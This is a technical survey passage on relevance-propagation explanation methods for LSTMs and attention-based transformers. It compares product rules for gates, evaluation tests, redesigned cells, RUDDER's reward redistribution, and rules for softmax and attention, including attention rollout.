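Two papers from 2019 repeated the experiment with contextual decomposition, leave-one-out scores and the other product rules. Arras and colleagues score the effect of removing up to three words on a scale where random deletion is 0 and leave-one-out, computed from class probabilities, is 100.

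| Method | Most relevant first, correct sentences | Least relevant first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out, raw scores | 96 | 50 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Proportional, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
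| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

Leave-one-out has an advantage here because it ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test performs. Signal-take-all matches the raw-score version in both columns and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The equal split probably fails because the old memory passes through a product at every step, and each time the rule diverts half of its relevance to the forget gate. Ten steps back, less than a thousandth of the relevance remains on the direct path through the memory. The rest goes to whatever set the gates along the way, so a word's score depends heavily on its position in the sentence.

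All of this evidence comes from one weak network, which classified 46.3% of the full sentences correctly into five classes. The gap between signal-take-all and the other product rules is too wide for the network's weakness to explain, but the small differences among the top methods may not hold for other networks.

The scores also reflect negation. Arras and colleagues generated two-word phrases in the pattern of "not good" and averaged the scores over 213 that the network classified as negative. The negation had a mean relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word had −1.4. In this network, enough of the negation's effect travels as content for signal-take-all to pick it up, although one might expect a negation to work mainly through the gates, by changing how the network treats the next word. The phrases were selected, however, because the researchers kept only negations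 that the network usually recognised. It almost never recognised the negation of a negative word, and classified only 1% of such phrases as neutral and 18% as very negative.

### Adding and subtracting with one memory cell

Deletion tests do not show the true relevance of a word, so Arras and colleagues built a task in which the correct relevances seem clear. The network reads a sequence of two-dimensional vectors, each holding one number. The numbers n_a and n_b are in the second coordinate of their vectors, and all the others are in the first. The network must output n_a + n_b in one version of the task and n_a − n_b in the other. In a correct explanation, the relevance of n_a should rise in line with its value in both versions. The relevance of n_b should rise in line with its value for the sum and fall in line with it for the difference, and the other numbers should have zero relevance.

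The networks were as small as possible, with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. They were trained on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. For each version, the researchers collected 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on separate validation sequences. About half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs met that threshold. The table gives the average correlations between relevance and input value, in percent, and the share of total absolute relevance that went to the two numbers that mattered.

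| Method | Addition: n_a, n_b | Subtraction: n_a, n_b | Subtraction: share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 99.96, 99.95 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Signal-take-all | 99.995, 99.995 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 99.99, 99.99 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997, 99.997 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Equal split | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |
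| Proportional, absolute values | 7.0, 12.4 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |

Four methods pass the addition test, but only Gradient×Input and signal-take-all pass the subtraction test. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the two numbers, so the network uses its gates to keep track of which came first.

Arras and colleagues suggest reasons for the surprising failures of leave-one-out and contextual decomposition. During training the network always saw exactly two relevant numbers, so its output may be erratic when one is removed. Contextual decomposition may fail because it splits the sigmoid inaccurately when gates are close to 0 or 1. The first explanation makes it harder to call leave-one-out wrong, since the method measures exactly how the network's output changes when a number is removed. It fails here because the standard of correctness is the subtraction that the network learned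 on normal inputs, and the network behaves differently when a number is missing.

The design also avoids the hardest case for signal-take-all, an input that controls whether another input is stored. In the older task this one is based on, separate markers indicated which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because nobody knows how much relevance a marker should get. But a marker's whole purpose is to let another input through, so it probably acts on a gate. Passing the subtraction test therefore shows that the rule tracks the quantities stored in the memory, but provides no evidence about inputs that control the storing.

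Gradient×Input passes both arithmetic tests but lags well behind in the deletion test. Arras and colleagues therefore present the arithmetic tests as a minimum requirement, because a method can pass them and still explain a larger network badly.

### What happens when gates are treated like any other neuron

Before these experiments, Ancona and colleagues had reported much worse results for backward methods on LSTMs. Their test picks random groups of n inputs, sets each group to zero, and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the group's scores. DeepLIFT's results closely followed those of Integrated Gradients on most networks but diverged from them on an LSTM that classified film reviews, and Ancona and colleagues advised against using this form of DeepLIFT wherever inputs multiply one another.

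These results rely on ordinary derivatives at the gates, so Arras and colleagues consider them inconclusive. Ancona and colleagues acknowledged that LRP had given interesting results on LSTMs with an adjusted product rule. They objected that the adjustment did not fit their formulation of LRP as a modified gradient and so required purpose-built code.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide the missing evidence in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They suspected that the results were poor because the gates took part in the backward pass, so they treated each gate as a weight that changes from step to step. For LRP, this is the same as signal-take-all. They made the same change to DeepLIFT, using a reference input in which all word embeddings are zero.

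One test of relevance methods uses subject-verb agreement. A verb that follows "the link provided by the editor above" must be singular because its subject, "link", is singular. The network reads the words before the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, and a relevance method scores a hit if it ranks the subject as the most relevant word. Another test joins ten sentences from different documents and has the network classify the combined text. The method scores a hit if the word it ranks as most relevant comes from a document of the predicted class. Both tests leave the network's input unchanged, so they avoid the broken sentences that deletion produces.

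The table shows the percentage of hits for their LSTMs. LIMSSE, their own method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on thousands of short excerpts from the text.

| Method | Subject of the verb | Mixed newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates as weights | 86 | 79 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 85 | 78 |
| Leave-one-out | 86 | 60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 78 | 60 |
| Gradient×Input | 73 | 59 |
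| LIMSSE | 67 | 83 |
| Last word before the verb | 66 | – |
| Random word | 27 | 22 |

LRP and DeepLIFT are the only methods near the top of both columns, and were also the most consistent across the other architectures Poerner and colleagues tried. DeepLIFT's earlier failure on LSTMs therefore seems to have come from how it handled products. However, the comparison is not controlled, since the two studies used different networks, tasks and measures as well as different gate rules.

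In the agreement test, always choosing the word just before the verb already finds 66% of the subjects. The subject is also not the only legitimate clue to whether the verb is plural. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" signals a plural verb, but a method that picks it gets no hit. The test looks only at the top-scoring word, so it provides no evidence on whether the other words' relevance scores are any good.

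Poerner and colleagues also evaluated the older LSTM method that Murdoch and colleagues had outperformed in most of their tests. It measures how much of each step's memory survives the later forget gates and reaches the output. On the LSTM's verbs it matched LRP at 86%. Poerner and colleagues still advise against it because it tracks only the memory's additive path. A word can also influence later steps through the output h_(t−1), which feeds into the new content, and signal-take-all does send relevance along that route.

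### The same test, with lower scores

Hao applied signal-take-all to a larger LSTM, a language model with two layers of 650 units each, and got much lower figures. He used sentences built from fixed patterns and explained the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The subject had the largest absolute relevance in 65% of the simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", but in only 16% of sentences with a relative clause, such as "that the parents hate", between the subject and verb.

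Hao interprets these numbers as facts about the model. Across the sentence patterns, the model predicted the verb more accurately where the subject ranked first more often, with a correlation of 0.65, and Hao concludes that the model matches verbs to their subjects. Poerner and colleagues instead assumed that an accurate network relies on the subject, and used the same measure to grade the explanation methods. Hao and Poerner's group therefore each assume what the other is testing. A low score could occur because the model uses other clues or because the rule misplaces relevance, and the measure does not show which.

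The simplest pattern, in which only "The" and the noun come before the verb, is the most problematic for the rule. The model got all these sentences right, and only the noun carries information about number, yet "The" received more relevance than the noun in about a third of the cases. This may be because LRP divides up the whole difference between the two verb scores, including any preference for one verb form that doesn't depend on the noun. Some of that preference can be assigned to "The". Comparing the singular and plural versions of each sentence would remove it, but LRP scores describe one input at a time.

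### Fifty nearly identical maps

In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) tried the rule on a network that summarizes news articles. One LSTM reads the article, another writes the summary, and an early form of attention connects them. Unlike a sentence classifier, this network has many outputs to explain, so they computed a separate relevance map over the article for each of the first 50 words of a summary.

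The 50 maps for a given article were almost identical. One summary was about a video, but the word "video" did not stand out in the article's maps. Tuckey and colleagues then averaged the absolute relevances over the 50 maps and used the averages to choose which words to delete from the article. For one text, removing the most important 7% of the words reduced the summary to repetitions of the placeholder for unknown words, while removing the least important 7% left it readable. For another text, the two deletions did similar damage, and the appearance of the maps did not indicate which would pass this test.

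This is a serious warning about trusting a plausible map, but it is weaker evidence against signal-take-all in particular. The network's summaries were already poor before any words were deleted, and the researchers judged the damage by reading the results. They based the order of deletion on an average of the maps, so they did not test whether any single map explains its own word. They also divided the biases' relevance equally among the inputs, a variant that had done slightly worse in the first film-review test. The nearly identical maps may also be accurate. When Tuckey and colleagues cut off the relevance flowing back through attention, the maps hardly changed, which suggests that the writing network relied mostly on the single state it received from the reading network.

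### When a gate holds the number

Arras and colleagues, who advocate the signal-take-all rule, report that its results on the arithmetic tasks get worse when the LSTM has more than one memory cell, though they give no figures. They suspect that larger networks also use gates to store the values of the input numbers. They note that the same thing can happen with addition when all the numbers are positive.

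Signal-take-all can fail when the network encodes a number in the gate instead of the signal. Suppose the network has to store 0.7. If it sets the signal to 0.7 and opens the gate fully, signal-take-all assigns relevance to the number correctly. The network can also use a large bias to hold the signal near 1 and set the gate to 0.7. The product is the same, but all the relevance goes to the signal, where the bias absorbs it, and the number gets none. A gate cannot hold a negative value, which is probably why the addition task with signed numbers caused no difficulty in the smallest networks.

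The network behaves identically in both cases, and only the position of the number inside the cell has changed. Arras and colleagues suggest either redesigning the LSTM so that its gates cannot carry such values or using a product rule that gives the gates a share of the relevance.

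## Long sequences, and information that acts through a gate

An LSTM repeats the same few operations at every step, so an effect that is small at one step can become large over a hundred steps. A product rule that works well on a short sentence may therefore give poor scores on a long sequence. The forget gate and the addition in the memory line cause most of this problem.

### How relevance fades along the memory

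Arras and colleagues trace relevance back through a slightly simplified LSTM, in which the new content z_t depends only on the current input and not on the previous output h_(t−1). If a memory cell starts at zero, its value at the last step T is a sum with one term for each step s:

```
c_T = Σ_s (f_(s+1) · … · f_T) · i_s · z_s
```

Each term is what step s wrote into the memory, multiplied by every later forget gate. With signal-take-all at the products and the epsilon rule at the sums, a relevance of R arriving at c_T divides in proportion to these terms:

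```
R_s = (f_(s+1) · … · f_T) · i_s · z_s · R / c_T
```

If every forget gate is 0.9, the term from an input twenty steps back shrinks to 0.9^20 of its original size, or about 12%. At 0.99, 82% remains, and at 0.5, about a millionth.

Arras and colleagues conclude that only the last few steps will receive relevance unless the forget gate equals 1. This is true if all steps write similar amounts to the cell. With forget gates at 0.9, the last twenty steps of a long sequence then get about 88% of the relevance. But the formula divides by the final cell state c_T, which also fades. If the network stores one input and then keeps its input gate shut for twenty steps, only 12% of the stored value is left, yet that input still receives all the relevance.

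In the simplified cell, the fading accurately reflects forgetting. With the gates held fixed, deleting what step s wrote would change c_T by exactly that step's term, so a small share means that little of the input remains. In a full LSTM, however, an early input can also influence later steps through h_(t−1). Signal-take-all accounts for this influence on the new content but not on the gates, so an early input could matter a great deal by setting a gate and still receive no relevance for it.

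An experiment with plain gradients shows both accurate and misleading fading. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to sort artificial sequences of 100 steps into two classes. The sequences were noise, except that the researchers added 1 to one block of features for one class and subtracted 1 from it for the other. They measured how well the gradients matched the block, on a scale from 0 to 1.

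When the block was in the first 30 steps, the match was 0.000, but the network classified only 53.4% of the sequences correctly. It had hardly learned to use the block, so there was nothing for the gradients to detect. When the block was between steps 30 and 70, the match was still 0.000 even though accuracy was 98.6%, so the explanation missed a block that the network clearly used.

The second result does not carry over directly to LRP. Gradients shrink at saturated neurons, whereas the identity rule passes relevance through them unchanged, and gradients, unlike relevance, are not divided by what remains in the memory. The measure also depends on the size of the scores, not only their position. Even with the block at the very end and perfect accuracy, the LSTM reached only 0.019. Ismail and colleagues solved the problem by adding an attention mechanism to the network that lets the cell reread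 earlier inputs at every step, which raised the match to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions of the block.

### When contributions cancel

Dividing by c_T causes a separate difficulty because the terms in the sum can have either sign. As in any weighted sum, terms that nearly cancel get very large shares, and a small change in one term can halve those shares. With a relevance of 1, contributions of 5 and −4.9 get shares of 50 and −49, but contributions of 5 and −4.8 get 25 and −24.

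A memory that passes close to zero partway through a sequence can also distort the scores. Suppose the forget gate stays at 1 and three steps write 2, −1.999 and 3. The memory goes from 2 to 0.001, then to 3.001. If the relevance at the end is also 3.001, the epsilon rule without its stabiliser returns the three contributions exactly. With a stabiliser of 0.001, the value that Arras and colleagues used on film reviews, the rule divides by 0.002 instead of 0.001 at the middle step. The first two inputs get about 1 and −1, half of what they contributed, and the third still gets about 3.

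### Cells built to be explained

Arras and colleagues propose changing the cell so that its memory neither fades nor mixes signs. Their first redesigned cell computes

```
z_t = a · σ(W_z x_t + b_z)        new content, always positive
i_t = σ(U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + c_(t−1)         memory
h_t = o_t ⊙ a′ · tanh(c_t)        output
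```

Here a and a′ are constants between 1 and 4.

Removing the forget gate is equivalent to fixing it at 1. The product of forget gates disappears from the formula, so an input's term stays the same size however long the sequence is. But the cell can no longer erase anything. According to the tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019), forget gates were added to the original design so that a cell could reset itself when its contents were no longer needed.

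Experiments on prediction accuracy suggest that this loss often matters. *LSTM* (2015) compared variants of the architecture and found that removing the forget gate significantly hurt performance on speech, handwriting and music. *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) reports a similar drop in performance for a newer recurrent language model. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) kept only the forget gate, the opposite of the LRP redesign, and got better results on five tasks than with all three gates. The effect depends on the task, however. *"Forget" the Forget Gate* (2021) fixed the gate at 1 and replaced the tanh for new content with a sigmoid, as Arras and colleagues do, and its network became better at detecting abnormal events in videos.

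The sigmoid keeps every contribution to the memory positive, so contributions cannot cancel and the memory can only grow. It would drift upward even on irrelevant inputs. Arras and colleagues counter this with a negative bias. A bias of −5 reduces the sigmoid's output for an input of zero from 0.5 to about 0.007. They give the input gate a negative bias for the same reason.

When a cell can only add evidence, the network has to collect evidence against a class in a different cell and give that cell a negative weight in the output layer. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel in that layer, but only once per prediction instead of at every step.

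The redesign also removes connections. The new content depends only on the current input, which makes the simplified derivation above exact, and the gates depend only on earlier outputs. The network can therefore no longer open a gate in response to the current word, which can affect only the gates of later steps.

A second version of the cell also drops the output gate. An output gate can hide a stored value for many steps until a later input reveals it, so an early input's contribution depends on later ones. Without forget and output gates, later inputs cannot erase or hide what an earlier one wrote, which Arras and colleagues call the Markov property. The drawback is that the cell exposes everything it stores at every step. In the comparison of LSTM variants, removing either the output gate or the input gate significantly hurt performance on speech and handwriting, but not on music.

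The third version has no gates, and its memory is c_t = z_t + c_(t−1). It has no products, so it needs no product rule, and Arras and colleagues describe its division of relevance as perfect. The final memory is a sum with one term per input, and no term depends on any other input, so shuffling the sequence leaves the memory unchanged. The network can therefore use the order only if the inputs themselves encode it, for example by including the time. Arras and colleagues say the network can still solve sequential problems because different cells can learn biases that make them specialise in different time steps, but this seems too optimistic.

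Arras and colleagues expect the redesigned networks may need more memory cells to match a standard LSTM, but they did not measure the difference. The accuracy experiments give only a rough idea of it, because most of them removed only one part of a cell.

### Rewards that arrive late

The redesign came out of work on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The reward often arrives long after the action that led to it, so the agent has to work out which action deserves the credit. Temporal-difference learning, a standard approach, passes information about a reward back one step per episode and shrinks it each time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the first correction to reach a state i steps before the end is α^(i+1) times the reward, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the first correction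 to reach a state ten steps back is a hundred-billionth of the reward.

Their method, RUDDER, turns this into an attribution problem. It trains an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward from the sequence of states and actions, divides the prediction among the steps, and gives each step its share as an immediate reward. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same, because each policy's expected total reward is unchanged. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards for it.

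Conservation therefore has a practical use here, since the shares have to add up to the total. Fading is especially harmful because the early steps need the credit. The input also has to be arranged with care. Brandstetter's *Blog post to RUDDER* describes an agent that must pick up a key to reach a treasure. If every state shows that the agent holds the key, the LSTM can predict the reward from the last step alone and does not need to store the pickup. RUDDER's inputs therefore describe changes between steps, so the key appears only once and the LSTM has to store it.

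Arras and colleagues used a similar task to compare the product rules. An agent moves left or right along a line and can collect a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the bag, and the whole reward comes at the end. They trained an LSTM of the second redesigned type, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the reward. Its input at each step was four binary features, one each for the bag, a coin and the two possible moves.

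Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag. The network had stored the bag in memory and used that record to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the bag affected the prediction through a gate. The proportional rule and the equal split both gave relevance to the bag and to the moves that led to it. In a second episode, the agent collected coins without the bag, and those coins received no relevance.

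In an idealised version with three coins, each coin adds 1 to the prediction, and signal-take-all gives each coin 1. The equal split gives each coin 0.5 and sends the remaining 1.5 through the gates to the stored record of the bag. That record is itself a product of new content and an input gate, so if biases are ignored, the bag and the input gate each get 0.75. The input gate takes the outputs of earlier steps as input, so its relevance continues backward, which may be how the earlier moves get their share. Without the bag the reward would have been zero, so the bag's leave-one-out score would be 3.

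Some relevance never reaches an input. At the first step, the gate has no earlier output to pass relevance back to, so the relevance that arrives there stays with the gate's bias. Arras and colleagues found that this happened mainly at the first input gate, and they describe the amount as small.

These results reverse the ranking from the film reviews, where the proportional rule and the equal split did little better than random deletion. The redesigned cell explains part of the change. It has no forget gate, so the equal split no longer diverts half of the memory's relevance at every step. The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all also fails here. It expands the product around a signal of zero, but the signal now comes from a sigmoid, which never reaches zero. The evidence is limited to plots for two episodes, and Arras and colleagues did not test whether an agent would learn faster from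 these scores. Still, the experiment shows that signal-take-all can miss an event on which the whole reward depends. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that using gates without giving them relevance may lead to inconsistencies.

### Crediting changes in the prediction

RUDDER eventually avoided the question of how to pay a gate. Its first version used Integrated Gradients for Atari video games. The final version has the LSTM predict the total reward after every step, and credits each step with the change in that prediction:

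```
R_t = F(x_1, …, x_t) − F(x_1, …, x_(t−1))
```

These differences add up to the final prediction minus a constant starting value. In the moneybag task, if an agent with the bag usually goes on to collect three coins, the prediction should rise by about 3 when it picks up the bag. Collecting those three coins then changes the prediction little, and an unexpected fourth raises it by about 1. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the bag acts through a gate or through content.

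Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prefer these differences because they do not depend on later events, whereas an early step's share under LRP and Integrated Gradients does. In the equal-split example, the bag gets a quarter of the number of coins that follow, so the same action would earn 0.75 in an episode with three coins and 1.25 in one with five. This variation adds noise to the rewards the agent learns from.

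The LSTM for the Atari games still resembles the redesigned cells. It has no forget or output gates, its new content comes only from the layer below, and its input gate receives input only from other memory cells. But it keeps the signed tanh for new content, since the method no longer divides by a sum whose terms might cancel. It also passes the memory on without a tanh, so a cell can count without saturating.

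RUDDER still used LRP for one artificial task with two states, charged and discharged, and two actions. Discharging from the charged state earns a reward of 10, which the agent receives only at the end of the episode, while discharging again earns 1 immediately. As the delay grew, RUDDER learned the task from exponentially fewer observations than standard methods. LRP scores can therefore work as rewards, at least in a task this small with an LSTM of five memory cells.

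Differences in prediction depend on how the network was trained. RUDDER's LSTM learns to predict the expected total at every step as an additional task. An LSTM trained only on complete episodes might keep its prediction at zero until the first coin after the bag, and the coins would then receive all the credit, as they do under signal-take-all.

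## The first attempts to propagate relevance through attention, 2017 to 2021

Attention was first added to recurrent translation networks, and the first attempt to propagate relevance through it came in 2017, the same year as the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a system in which one recurrent network reads a Chinese sentence and another writes the English translation. Before writing each word, the system computes an attention weight for every Chinese word and adds up the reading network's states, weighted by these values.

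The paper applies standard rules. It uses the epsilon rule with ε = 0 for weighted sums, divides relevance between the two factors of a product in proportion to their values, and passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. It gives no rule for softmax, and it does not specify whether attention weights are fixed coefficients, which receive no relevance, or factors that share relevance with the states. The proportional rule also applies to the gates in the recurrent networks. A version of that rule later did little better than random deletion on LSTMs.

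Ding and colleagues used the scores to examine translation errors. One translation repeated the phrase "the history of". For the second "history", the most relevant words included the English "the" that the system had just written, so misplaced attention to the Chinese sentence was probably not the only cause. Another translation lost a negation. Both attention and relevance ranked the Chinese word for "not" highest, yet the system wrote "about" there, so a high score did not mean that the word had been translated. The paper contains only discussions of individual sentences like these, with no deletion test.

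### Ranking attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied the same rules to transformers that translate from English into Russian, German and French. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight attention heads. To find out which of these 48 heads mattered, the researchers stopped the backward pass at the heads. A head's relevance is the summed relevance of the neurons in its output, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over many generated words.

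In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest, and many of these had a recognisable role. Positional heads put their largest weight on the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, and syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its object. In the first layer, the head with the most relevance pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common.

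Voita and colleagues also used pruning as a check that did not depend on LRP. They multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate, penalised open gates, and continued training the encoder. The English-Russian model scored about 30 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and removing 38 of its 48 heads lowered that by only 0.15 points. With subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25 points. A subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads performing every role the researchers had identified.

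This supports the LRP ranking only indirectly, because the comparison is of roles rather than of the two rankings of individual heads. The surviving heads also kept learning, and some positional heads began to track syntax. A head could therefore contribute a lot to the original model's predictions and still be easy to replace.

### Source sentence against translation so far

A translation model chooses each word using both the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) used LRP to measure how much each contributes. LRP's conservation of relevance matters here because each contribution is measured as a share of the total.

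They replaced the epsilon rule with one that assigns relevance only to the positive terms of a sum. If the terms are 6 and −1, the 6 receives all the relevance. All relevance is then positive, which makes proportions easy to read, but the method cannot show evidence against a word. They had also tried giving negative terms equal weight, but rejected this because the resulting heatmaps did not look reasonable.

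For softmax, layer normalisation and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, they used a first-order Taylor expansion with zero as the reference point. If such an operation has n inputs x_i and an output f_j, each input's term is

```
z_ij = f_j(0)/n + x_i · ∂f_j/∂x_i
```

with the derivative taken at the actual input. The constant f_j(0) is shared equally, and the positive-only rule then divides the relevance in proportion to these terms.

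Softmax turns attention scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If both scores were zero, each weight would be 0.5, and splitting this constant equally between the two scores adds 0.25 to each term. For the larger weight, the score of 2 also adds 0.21 through its derivative, so its term is 0.46, while the term for the score of 0 stays at 0.25. The two scores therefore get 65% and 35% of that weight's relevance. For layer normalisation, the constant is zero because a vector of zeros stays at zero, so only the derivatives count.

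Voita and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 English-French sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew, and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. When they fed the model a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped at every position, even after a single wrong word. They connected this with hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text that is mostly unrelated to the source.

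Models trained with minimum risk training had the highest source share when given unrelated prefixes. This method lets a model learn from its own translations instead of always showing it correct prefixes. The result is consistent with an earlier finding by Sennrich and a co-author, made without LRP, that the method reduces hallucinations. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, also relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words. During training, the source's share first fell, then rose, and then changed only slowly.

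These comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the positive-only rule, like the epsilon rule, doubles relevance when it distributes relevance to both factors of a matrix product. If that happened here, it would tend to inflate the source's share, because relevance reaching the source words passes through the encoder's attention layers as well as the decoder's. Models with the same architecture would share much of this bias.

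### Attention rollout

Another approach used only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, point out that the weights in an upper layer apply to vectors that already mix many tokens, so the weights do not show which input tokens mattered. Their method, attention rollout, traces this mixing back to the input. It averages the attention matrices of each layer's heads into one matrix W, replaces W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices of all layers together.

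Suppose that in each of two layers, token 1 gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself. With the skip connection, these weights become 0.6 and 0.4 for token 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 for token 2. After two layers, token 1's vector draws 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 from token 1 and 0.52 from token 2. The top layer's attention alone would give 0.2 and 0.8.

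Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with this ranking, compared with 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention. They also tested a pretrained model for film-review sentiment, using gradients for the comparison instead. There the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it produces the same map whichever class the user wants to explain.

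### Relevance, gradients and rollout combined

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) combined LRP and rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They first used the propagation formula that corresponds to Gradient×Input to check what happens to relevance where a transformer combines two computed signals, u and v. For a sum, u gets u/(u + v) of the relevance and v gets v/(u + v), so the total is unchanged. For a matrix product, each factor gets the full amount, so the total doubles.

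Skip connections cause a different problem. They add a block's input to its output, and the two can nearly cancel, as can the terms of an ordinary weighted sum. If the input is 100 and the output is −99, a relevance of 1 splits into 100 for the input and −99 for the output. There is a skip connection around every attention and feed-forward layer.

Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the scores after both operations. If S_u and S_v are the sums of the scores in the two signals and R is the total that arrived, the scores in u become

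```
new R_u = R_u · (R / S_u) · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|)
```

and v follows the same formula. In the example, 100 and −99 become about 0.503 and 0.497. In a matrix product S_u and S_v are equal, so each factor keeps half of its scores. That is the same result as AttnLRP's equal split, without the derivation.

At skip connections, the repair turns the −99 into a positive score, so a signal that counted against the output now appears to support it. The formula also uses only the sum of each signal's scores. If one signal contains scores of 100 and −99, and the other contains −99 and 100, both sums are 1 and the scores stay as large as they were.

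In each block, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads, and adds the identity matrix, then multiplies the matrices from all blocks together as in rollout. The explanation is the product's row for the classification token, an extra token whose final vector feeds the classifier, rather than the relevance that reaches the input. The gradients make the map depend on the chosen class, unlike rollout's, but the scores no longer add up to the output and none can be negative.

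The main test was a deletion test, which measured a vision transformer's accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs as pixels were removed. A vision transformer treats square patches of an image as tokens. The figures are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 |
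| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention layer | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Relevance and gradients, last block only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Full method | 17.0 | 54.2 |

With plain LRP, accuracy fell almost equally fast in both orders, so the scores hardly separated relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. Stopping at the last attention layer worked far better, which suggests that errors accumulate in the layers below. But plain LRP had no correction for matrix products, so this result does not apply to later variants. The last two rows show that rollout added only one or two points, and that relevance and gradients in the last block accounted for most of the performance.

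### Dropping LRP

A few months later, the same team removed LRP from the method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). They replaced the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself, still multiplied by its gradient. On the ImageNet test, the areas were 17.3 and 54.6, slightly worse in one order and slightly better in the other. LRP needs special code for every type of layer, whereas the new version only reads weights and gradients from the attention layers.

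Chefer and colleagues also wanted to cover models in which one sequence attends to another, such as a question that attends to an image. The first method handled only self-attention, in which tokens attend to others in the same sequence. On a task that turns explanations of an object detector into outlines of the objects, the new method raised average precision from 7.2 to 13.1. However, the first method had no rules for attention between sequences, and Chefer and colleagues had to improvise a version of it for this test, so the gain is not evidence against LRP. The near tie on ImageNet is a fairer comparison, and it shows that LRP added almost nothing to this combination, in which gradients already supplied similar information.

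### How a score of zero makes relevance explode

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the problems with the early propagation methods mainly to softmax. In the table of rules, the entries for softmax and normalisation in the last row follow their account.

| Method | Softmax | Products in attention | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2017 | Not stated, probably identity rule | Not stated | None in the model |
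| Voita and colleagues, 2019 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | Not stated |
| Voita and colleagues, 2020 | Taylor expansion, constant shared equally | Positive-only rule | Taylor expansion |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | Identity rule | Full relevance to each factor, then rescaling | Identity rule |

The two attention scores of 2 and 0 from the earlier example are enough to show the problem.

1. The score of 0 produces an attention weight of 0.12. The head copies some content with this weight, so the weight can receive relevance, say 0.3.
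2. The identity rule passes the 0.3 to the score of 0. Sharing the constant equally also gives this score a nonzero amount.
3. The score is the dot product of a query and a key. Suppose its terms are 3 and −3. The epsilon rule divides each term by their sum, which is 0, plus ε. If ε is 0.000001, the terms get 900,000 and −900,000.
4. These amounts flow on to the query and the key and into the layers below, where further divisions of this kind can enlarge them again.

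A score close to zero causes the same problem. If the terms add up to 0.001, their shares are still about 900 and −900. The fault is hard to locate because it becomes visible only one step below the softmax. An operation that maps zero to zero is safe, because the usual rules assign no relevance to an output of zero. Softmax and the sigmoid do not map zero to zero.

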